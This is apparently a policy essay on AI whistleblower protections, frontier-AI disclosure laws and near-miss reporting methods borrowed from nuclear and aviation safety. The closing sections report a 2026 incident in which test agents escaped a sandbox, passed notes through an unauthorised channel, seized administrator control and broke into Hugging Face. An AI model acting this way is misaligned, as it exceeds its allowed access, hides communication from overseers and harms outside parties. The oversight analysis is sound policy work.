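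Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill of that name could still leave out employees who report violations of state AI laws and evaluators hired to test models. The gap for employees is large because states have written most of the American rules on frontier AI.

Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending in November. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), a separate House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state frontier safety laws with federal ones. The duties Saxena lists do not include protecting whistleblowers, so Congress could conceivably override California's protections without passing Grassley's.

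The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects more people. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants and former staff, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and they can report inside the company or directly to an authority. They can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill, as Legisletter summarises it, protects disclosures to the press.

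The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of EU law, including conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, so it generally does not cover dangerous conduct that is lawful. But the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a grave danger can be a breach. The directive's protections have applied to reports under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel in November 2025 through which insiders can report anonymously and exchange messages with officials. An employee in San Francisco could use the channel, but would probably have to rely on American law if fired.

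### Secrets, false alarms and grudges

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep secrets. A leak could help criminals defeat a model's safeguards or help competitors copy a training method. Employees who break confidentiality agreements can be sued. Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, notes in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that Christopher Wylie took this risk when he revealed how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook profiles.

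Confidential reporting answers most of this objection. Since 2016 a federal law has protected people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. It does not clearly protect people who report a danger that breaks no law, which SB 53 and Grassley's bill are meant to do. But when a warning is confidential, the public may never learn of it, and the official who receives it may do little, as the agency that received Lochridge's warning did.

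False alarms are harder to deal with. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how many of them succeed, since companies have less reason to obey the law if they expect to be punished even when they comply. This argument depends on investigators being able to tell true reports from false ones. An accountant can check an allegation of fraud against a company's books, but there is no accepted method for checking a forecast that a future model will escape human control.

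Lowering the standard of belief required for protection would bring in more warnings, both correct and mistaken. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a government-run AI project should consider protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. That may be sensible for confidential reports, where a mistake takes up some of investigators' time. It would be riskier if each report automatically stopped a project, because people can have good reason to doubt a system that works, as the later reactor-cooling tests suggested.

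At least a third of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample seemed to be angry with their employers. Such anger matters a great deal if the evidence is one person's memory of a conversation, but hardly at all if it is a document. The Brown & Williamson documents that Merrell Williams copied would have been just as damning whatever he thought of the company.

Employers also worry that poor performers will report a danger to avoid dismissal. California's law, SB 53, still lets a company dismiss a whistleblower for unrelated reasons, but the company has to prove them. OpenAI and the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner disagreed about why it fired him in April 2024, after he had sent the board a memo criticising its security. OpenAI said he had leaked information and that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. He said the company had told him the memo was a major reason. SB 53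 did not exist then, so OpenAI never had to prove its account in court under that standard.

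## What must AI developers disclose by law before harm occurs?

An insider must decide alone whether to speak out, and may lose a career for it. A disclosure law instead requires the company to report. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws for frontier AI developers since 2025, and the European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties. A disclosure law can apply before anyone is harmed, but its usefulness depends on what the legislature decided in advance that companies must disclose, and to whom.

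### The case for forced transparency

After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's 2024 AI safety bill, he asked a group of academics for advice. The group, whose leaders included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Its near-term priorities were transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

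The California group saw the tobacco and oil industries as warnings because both had research on the dangers of their products while legislators argued for decades without it. The group reasoned that a duty to publish would have let governments act earlier. It also argued that governments need not wait for an AI disaster, since people could predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous harm without seeing one explode.

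Disclosure also appeals to people who doubt that AI is very dangerous. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the state as starting with structured transparency to build evidence for later regulation without freezing a valuable technology. If developers' tests find little danger, publishing the results should weaken the case for stricter rules.

Disclosure laws have a gap because a company can disclose only what it has found out. The tobacco industry had studied nicotine, so Brown & Williamson's lawyer could write in 1963 that it was addictive. An AI developer that never tests whether its model can deceive its staff has no result to publish. To address this, California's SB 53 requires developers to write and follow a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, but it lets each company write its own. The California Assembly analysis of the bill called this a "very light-touch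 approach". Newsom said the law "does a little, not enough", according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) calculations. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts most duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework, and explain any important change within 30 days. When they release a model, they must summarise their tests for catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders took part.

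Models that a company uses only internally get less scrutiny. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. The public does not see these summaries.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it to resemble California's law. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three states' laws use "the same core regulatory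 template" and describes independent audits as Illinois's main addition.

The European rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

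The table compares the four sets of rules. The New York entries come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois entries come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version the governor signed.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
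|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plans and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 calculations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | As California | As California | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 calculations |
| What they must publish | Safety plan; a report with each new model | As California | As California, plus a redacted audit report each year | Under the code, summaries where needed to limit risk; full versions go to the EU's AI Office |
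| Reportable incident | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer | As California | As California | Death or serious harm to health, property, the environment or rights; disruption of infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after forming a reasonable belief; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | As New York | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
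| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| False statements | Punishable unless made in good faith and reasonable | As California | As California | Punishable when made in answer to an official request |

The American penalties for failing to report an incident or making a false statement apply only to large developers. A research company with billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell would have to report an incident, but it would face no fine under these provisions for failing to do so. CalMatters (2025) wrote that SB 53 targets only companies with $500 million in revenue. The reporting duty also covers companies with less revenue, but that description is close to how the law will work.

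SB 53's rule against false statements resembles the one used against FirstEnergy over Davis-Besse, and neither requires proof that a disaster was likely. But the nuclear regulator had sent FirstEnergy written questions, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to question developers this way. New York's new oversight office may write rules that require more information after an incident, and the EU's AI Office can already demand documents and test models itself.

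### Which incidents count

The three states define a "critical safety incident" in almost identical words. There are four kinds:

- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model), if someone dies or is injured as a result. **Requires death or injury.**
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which has the same threshold (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage) as California's whistleblower clause. **Requires harm.**
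- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". **Requires death or injury.**
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". **Requires no harm.**

Under these definitions, if a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. It also would not have to report a model that escaped its control without injuring anyone, unless the model had deceived the developer. An authority trying to prevent a type of disaster that has never happened would most want to know about these events.

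New York's legislature originally chose a much wider definition. The first version of the RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, covered listed events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", whether or not harm followed. According to the National Law Review, the list included the theft or escape of model weights and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Near misses were therefore reportable until the 2026 rewrite replaced the list with California's.

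New York kept a stricter deadline for reporting incidents than California. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the governor had proposed California's 15 days and a duty to report that began only once an incident had definitely taken place. Legislators won a 72-hour deadline that starts when the company has facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. The earlier start matters because a company investigating its own failure can take weeks to become certain.

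### Would the Hugging Face break-in have counted?

According to OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 break-in, the company concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception clause of the state definitions could apply.

Two parts of that clause look easy to satisfy. The agents were taking a test designed to measure their hacking ability, not to make them deceive OpenAI. SB 53 also lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as a source of catastrophic risk. It is less clear whether the agents used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". They communicated through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised and did not know about. A lawyer for the state could call that deception, but a lawyer for OpenAI could reply that the agents went through a hole in the network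 without lying to anyone. The statute does not define deception, and no court has interpreted it.

Of the three state laws, only California's was then in force. If the break-in qualified, and if OpenAI discovered it in the legal sense on 20 July, the company had until 4 August to report it. The New York and Illinois rules would have set a deadline of 23 July, but OpenAI's lawyers could have made the same argument that no report was due. New York's original law would probably have required a report, because OpenAI's controls had plainly failed.

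The European code is the clearest of the four on this point. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, that resulted from a model's involvement. The deadline in this case would have been 25 July. It is unclear whether the rules covered the model, because the AI Act governs models placed on the European market and an unreleased internal model carried out most of the attack. The AI Office also could not impose fines until 2 August.

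### What the laws have produced so far

No official count of incident reports exists. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, Cal OES's page on the law, describes developers' quarterly summaries but gives no figures. Reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so nothing public shows whether OpenAI reported the break-in. Beginning on 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual summary that combines the figures and removes companies' names. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Because the laws cover only a handful of companies, even a combined figure may be hard to publish without revealing whose incidents they were. The statutes also forbid including anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.

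California has also not announced any penalty under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta's November suit against OpenAI used older laws that let a judge order changes, while SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. It is not known whether OpenAI had reported any of its 80-odd losses of control as critical safety incidents, and most would probably fall outside SB 53's definition.

The published safety plans have been more useful, because outsiders can hold a company to them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own plan required, Fortune reported. OpenAI had classed the model as high-risk in cybersecurity. It replied that the plan's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. The state has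 not publicly taken a side. The plan gave the group something to compare the release with, but OpenAI had written the disputed wording and was also the first to interpret it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. It expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The first eleven months have largely matched this prediction. The known demands for information, from the FTC and Bonta, both relied on powers that predate SB 53.

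### A model of incident reporting

Economic theory can help explain why a reporting law may achieve little even if every company formally complies. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, modelled a company that sells an AI system to a business customer. The company chooses how much effort, *e*, to put into preventing harm. This effort lowers the chance of harm from θ to θ − *e*, but each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. The company weighs these costs against the penalties it expects to pay if harm occurs and somebody can prove it.

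A reporting law adds another expected penalty. Its size is μ × ρ, where μ measures how much a report would cost the company and ρ is the probability that an incident reaches the regulator in a form it can act on. The company's best choice becomes

*e* = (*X* + μρ) / *k*

where *X* is the pressure it already faces from customers and auditors and *k* reflects the cost of effort. Effort stops rising once the chance of harm is zero. The law therefore adds effort almost in proportion to ρ. The match is not exact, because customers check a safer product less often, which slightly reduces *X*.

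Burnat and Davidson give an invented example in which the chance of harm starts at 60%. The customer cannot easily switch suppliers, so it has little reason to monitor the product, and the company makes only enough effort to reduce the chance to 37%. With a reporting law that sets μ at 0.4, where the ordinary penalty for proven harm is 1, their equations put the remaining chance of harm at about 2% if every incident reaches the regulator. If only one in four does, the chance is about 28%, not far below the 37% without the law.

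ρ can be very small if some failures are lost at each step. Suppose half of all serious failures meet the legal definition, the company notices 80% of those, it reports half of what it notices, and officials can use half the reports. Then only one failure in ten has any effect. μ matters just as much. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that can be fined under SB 53, and a far smaller share for the largest.

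The model organises the question but provides no evidence about how any real developer behaves. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that they did not fit it to data. The central result on reporting also follows almost directly from the assumption that a reported incident costs the company money. The incidents in the model are harms that have already occurred, but a law meant to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe has to rely on reports of events that hurt nobody, and the company would need a reason to report those as well.

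In the same model, independent audits are the strongest single remedy because they produce evidence the company does not control. Burnat and Davidson add that an auditor contributes little if it shares the company's interest in looking careful. To guard against this, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the findings. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor and can forbid copying or note-taking. The state receives only the redacted report. The audit checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, including following its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass.

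### Anthropic's prospectus

Securities law also forces companies to disclose dangers. A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must first file a prospectus with the SEC, describing its business and the main risks to it. If the prospectus contains an important falsehood or omission, investors who bought the shares and lost money can generally recover damages from the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. For a large share sale, the company could owe billions of dollars, far more than SB 53's fines.

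Anthropic's prospectus became public in October 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what its insurance could cover. The company also disclosed an FTC demand for information, presumably the one sent that month. Its liabilities included "uncapped indemnities", which are promises to cover another party's losses with no upper limit, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance had not fully paid for.

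The warning about catastrophe is weak evidence that Anthropic expects one. Lawyers list every serious risk they can think of in a prospectus, because an investor who was warned cannot easily claim to have been deceived. The filing's specific facts are more informative. It confirms an FTC demand that the agency would not normally make public, and it discloses indemnities and an uninsured part of the settlement, which affect how much money would be left for victims.

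A prospectus is written for people who might lose money on the shares, so it need not describe a danger to strangers unless the danger could affect the company's finances. Because investors can lose no more than they paid, a disaster that bankrupts the company costs them the same whether it kills a thousand people or a million. Securities law therefore gives the company little reason to discuss the difference.

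OpenAI does not appear to have published a prospectus. The SEC lets companies submit drafts confidentially and make them public as late as 15 days before they begin marketing the shares, so OpenAI could have submitted one without the public knowing. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, are already publicly traded and must describe their main risks in annual reports.

### The objections

Developers could argue that these laws force them to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. In 1985 the Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services, but opinions are harder to compel. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked California from requiring social-media companies to report how they define and police categories such as hate speech, and from requiring online services to assess and report the risk of children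 seeing harmful material. An assessment of catastrophic risk is also partly an opinion on a disputed subject. The state's best reply is that SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds and methods, and concerns the safety of a product rather than the content of users' speech. A duty to report that a model deceived its developer on a certain date would be easier to defend than a duty to publish risk assessments. No court appears to have ruled on whether these laws violate the First Amendment.

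xAI has raised both free speech and trade secrets in a challenge to a different Californian law, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block that law while the case continues. SB 53 gives companies more protection. They may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. An attorney general with a subpoena could then compare the two. This is a reasonable compromise for published documents. It is harder to see why trade secrets require the state to hide whether a company has reported any incidents at all.

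The burden looks modest because the laws affect only a few very rich companies, most of which already published safety plans and test results. A developer can satisfy the reporting rule for new models with the "system card" it would have released anyway. Deadlines that vary by state are a nuisance, though the shared definitions help. All three states can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule, and Illinois would want that rule to include audits. A wider definition of an incident would mean more paperwork, and too many trivial reports could make the important ones harder to find. But an office with a few competent engineers could have handled OpenAI's 80-odd losses of control.

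The objection about boilerplate is more serious. The company Burnat and Davidson describe documents only as much as its customers require, because more openness would make it easier to punish. They call this "proxy compliance". SB 53 adds another incentive to be vague, since it fines companies that break their own plans. A careful developer that promises to run a particular test before every release takes on more legal risk than one that promises to "consider appropriate testing", because it is much harder to show that the vague promise was broken.

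Vague documents would do more damage if they also protected the company from lawsuits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, proposed exempting frontier developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Under that bill, a developer that had published both documents could have negligently caused a catastrophe and owed the victims nothing.

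## How do other industries turn near misses into evidence?

American AI disclosure laws mostly ignore failures that hurt nobody. Nuclear regulators and airlines deliberately collect reports of such failures, because a record without disasters is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an activity has the same chance of disaster, *p*, on each of *n* independent trials. The chance of getting through all of them safely is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest *p* that a clean record cannot rule out with 95% confidence, set that expression equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

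*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for any *n* above 30. A surgeon who has performed a new operation 100 times without a death can rule out a death rate above 3% with 95% confidence, but a rate of 2% is still quite possible.

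The nuclear industry was in a similar position in 1975. According to the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), American commercial reactors had run for a combined total of about 200 years without any fuel melting. The upper bound on the risk was therefore 3/200, or 1.5% per reactor per year. With about 50 plants running, that record was compatible with three meltdowns every four years. The *Reactor Safety Study* instead estimated the risk by working out how a core could melt and how often each safety system was likely to fail, and put the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. To confirm that figure from operating history alone, 50 plants would have had to run for 1,200 years without a meltdown.

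The rule also assumes that the trials are alike. A reactor changes little from one year to the next, but AI developers keep building more capable models, so a safe record with earlier models is weaker evidence about the next one than 3/*n* implies.

### How the NRC scores a near miss

In 1978 a committee reviewing the *Reactor Safety Study* advised the NRC to apply the same kind of analysis to real failures as they happened. The agency started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme the following summer, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. A precursor is a near miss that completes some of the steps towards an accident. According to the NRC transcript *Discussion of ORNL Report, "Potential Precursors to Severe Core Damage"* (1982), Robert Bernero, who ran the agency's risk analysis division, told the commissioners that "you can't sit here and wait" for enough meltdowns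 to do statistics.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the current method. Plants must report safety-system failures and certain other events to the agency. Idaho National Laboratory screens the reports and discards about 85% of them. For each remaining report, an analyst decides whether a detailed calculation is needed and, if so, adapts a computer model of that plant to match what happened.

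The model contains event trees, each of which starts with a problem, such as a power cut, and branches at every safety barrier according to whether it works. The analyst marks which barriers failed in the near miss and leaves the others at their usual failure rates. The result is the conditional probability of core damage, meaning the chance that the remaining barriers would have failed too.

In February 1996, for example, a transformer shorted out during a storm and cut off outside power to the Catawba 2 reactor in South Carolina. A faulty breaker then kept an emergency generator from supplying its circuit for 2 hours and 25 minutes. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the remaining source of power had a 1-in-50 chance of failing, and the operators then had a 1-in-10 chance of not restoring power in time, the chance of both would be 1 in 500. The NRC's real model adds up many such paths,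 but its score for the event was also about 1 in 500.

When equipment is broken but nothing happens that would require it, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. A pump that was broken for three months therefore scores higher than one that was broken for a day. The analyst also looks for faults that overlapped. A generator that fails its monthly test may have been broken since it last passed. If the plant's other generator was down for maintenance for five days of that month, the analyst must calculate the risk separately for those five days, when neither was available.

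An event generally counts as a precursor if its score is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress. A second analyst checks every evaluation, and the plant's owner has 30 days to comment on a precursor before the NRC publishes the analysis.

### Adding up the scores

The scores can also be used to estimate how often accidents should happen. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the scores of all the precursors in a period, and *T* is the number of reactor-years, then

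accident rate ≈ (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₘ) / *T*

Suppose 100 reactors run for five years, or 500 reactor-years, without a meltdown. They have one near miss with a score of 0.02, four with 0.005 and twenty with 0.0005. The scores add up to 0.05, so the estimated rate is 0.05/500, or one meltdown in 10,000 reactor-years. The absence of meltdowns alone could not have ruled out a rate as high as one in 167 reactor-years.

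The estimate depends on how complete the list of events is. If the analysts had overlooked one near miss that deserved a score of 0.5, the true total would be 0.55 and the rate eleven times as high. Joseph Minarick, who led the first study, told the commissioners in 1982 that his team had rechecked a random 10% sample of the reports and concluded that it had found about 83% of the precursors.

The sum can also be too high. If an accident requires both a leak and a failed pump, a leak is scored by the chance of a pump failure and a pump failure is scored by the chance of a leak, so the sum counts the same accident twice. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compared this sum with three other formulas on the NRC's data for 1990–93. It could not determine which was closest to the true rate, because nobody knows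 that rate.

### The 1982 estimate and the industry's reply

Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, started with about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979. They selected 529 for detailed review, identified 169 as precursors and called 52 of those significant. They estimated 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, which is 34 to 90 times the theoretical rate from 1975. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one counted only meltdowns and severe damage can stop short of a meltdown.

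Three events accounted for much of the total. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the insulation around electrical cables. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the NRC put the chance of core damage from another fire that disabled as much equipment at 39%. At Rancho Seco in California in 1978, a dropped light bulb shorted out the power to some of the control-room instruments. The third event, the Three Mile Island accident, damaged the core and supplied about half of the estimate. William Cottrell, who directed the Oak Ridge centre responsible for the study, asked in its preface whether anyone could say that such an accident should have been expected every four years or every hundred. He thought the estimate could be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred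 times too high.

The industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, replied that the study's estimate was thirty times too high. An NRC memo, *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983), explains how the institute reached that figure. The institute counted reactor-years into 1982 but left out the precursors from the added period, which lowers the rate however safe the plants are. It also gave credit for repairs made after the accidents. Its better criticisms were that the event trees were too general to reflect each plant's equipment and gave operators too little credit for improvising. After considering all the reviews, the study's contractors lowered their estimate by less than a quarter.

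Both sides expected the repairs to make reactors safer, and the later record supports them. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) gives a final estimate of 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years for 1980–81. American commercial reactors have now run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown. By the 3/*n* rule, the meltdown rate over that period was probably below one per 1,300 reactor-years, so the 1982 estimate does not describe the later plants. We cannot tell from the record whether the repairs worked or the estimate was too high from the start.

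Minogue considered the overall accident rate the method's least reliable result because it depends most on extrapolation. The failure rate of one backup cooling system, for example, was based on just eight events. He had more confidence in the list of the worst near misses, which showed engineers what to fix first.

The NRC scored the condition of the Davis-Besse plant in 2002 at 6 in 1,000, or about 1 in 170. The score took into account the damaged reactor lid, a drain that debris could have blocked, and pumps that might have failed when the crew needed them. As of July 2024, it was the most recent significant precursor on the agency's list. The method's main limitation is that it needs an event to analyse, so the NRC could calculate the score only after workers had found the hole in the lid.

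### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

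The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. NASA still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the FAA pays for most of it. Controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it too. NASA's analysts remove the names, send the reporter a dated receipt, and alert the FAA or others to urgent hazards.

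The receipt protects a pilot who has broken a rule from a fine or suspension, provided the pilot filed within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and has had no other violation in the past five years. The FAA can still find that the pilot committed a violation, and the immunity does not cover crimes or accidents. Filing is free and may save a career, so pilots have a selfish reason to report as well as a public-spirited one. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million.

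NASA warns users not to infer how often something happens from the number of reports. More reports may mean more danger, or only that more people chose to report. The NRC has less of this problem because reporting is compulsory. Its inspectors work at every plant and would notice a missing report, and Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute". An AI regulator would find this harder to copy because no government inspector works inside a frontier developer's offices.

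Collecting data on near misses does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Federal accident investigators examined records of about 944,000 commercial flights at the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. Airliners and helicopters had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically 85 times, about once every 11,000 flights. The FAA already had the data, but it did not close the helicopter route until after the crash.

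### What near-miss records depend on

The NRC can score a near miss only because engineers know the steps that lead to a reactor core melting. Even so, their event trees had gaps. Minogue wrote that analysts could easily have predicted the sequence of equipment failures at Three Mile Island, but not the operators' mistaken actions. Researchers have proposed ways in which people might lose control of an AI system, but they have no agreed event tree and no measured failure rates for its branches. Someone could still list which safeguards failed in an AI incident, but would have to rely on personal judgment to estimate how likely the others were to fail.

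The result also depends on who does the scoring. The industry and the NRC's contractors started from the same events, but the industry's estimate was thirty times lower. When the NRC moved the precursor programme to a different office in 1998, the commissioners wrote that the programme's work should remain independent of the staff who license reactors.

A count of near misses means little without a denominator. OpenAI's 80-odd losses of control would be alarming in 1,000 test runs and much less so in 10 million. Counts can be compared over time only if the definition of an event stays the same. Sattison warned against reading long-term trends from the precursor reports because the NRC had often changed its screening rules and models.

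### The trouble with fixed ratios

Some safety managers treat small accidents as a guide to the risk of serious ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Many companies took this to mean that reducing small accidents would reduce deaths in proportion. A larger study in 1969 found 10 minor injuries and 600 harmless incidents for every serious injury. Fred Manuele, a safety engineer who tried to check Heinrich's work, could not find the original data.

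The bigger problem is that small and large accidents often have different causes, as at BP's Texas City refinery. Between 2003 and 2018, the injuries and illnesses that American private employers recorded each year fell by about a third, from 4.4 million to 2.8 million. Deaths at work fell by only about 6%, from 5,575 to 5,250.

The NRC's method avoids this by scoring each event separately. Thousands of workers could trip on the stairs at a nuclear plant without raising the estimated risk of a meltdown, but the Browns Ferry fire, which killed nobody, added more than a third of an expected accident by itself.

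## What do the AI break-ins and safety tests of 2026 show?

In 2026 AI agents entered computer systems belonging to companies, charities and governments without permission, mostly while developers were training or testing the agents. No deaths or injuries are known. These break-ins are the nearest AI equivalent to the near misses that the NRC scores at nuclear plants. Safety tests can also provide evidence of danger before anyone is hurt. Most of the evidence from break-ins and tests comes from the developers, so it matters who found each failure, how long it took to become public, and whether an outsider checked the account.

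### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in a sandbox that was meant to have no open internet connection, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents reached the internet on 8 July, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

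The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and some internal data, and gained administrator-level control of part of its network. OpenAI's customers were not affected. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious.

According to KQED, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help. It announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own network three days later. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI's staff learned that their company's agents had attacked Hugging Face when they asked it to cancel some exposed credentials and found that it had already done so. OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July, eight days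 after the attack ended.

The warning signs began in May. In one training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files it could not reach, so it tried to break into an internal service that supplied software to the agents. Other agents began leaving notes for each other in that service. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and an OpenAI team saw signs of this around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They shut it down, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

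OpenAI's staff had therefore seen at least three signs that agents were getting past its controls, and the repair they made on 5 and 6 July lasted about two days. According to the company's report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. The company acknowledges that earlier signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had also entered other outside systems.

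### Who checked OpenAI's account

OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, and asked two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Senator Josh Hawley later complained about OpenAI's redactions, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, apart from the cases it lists, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

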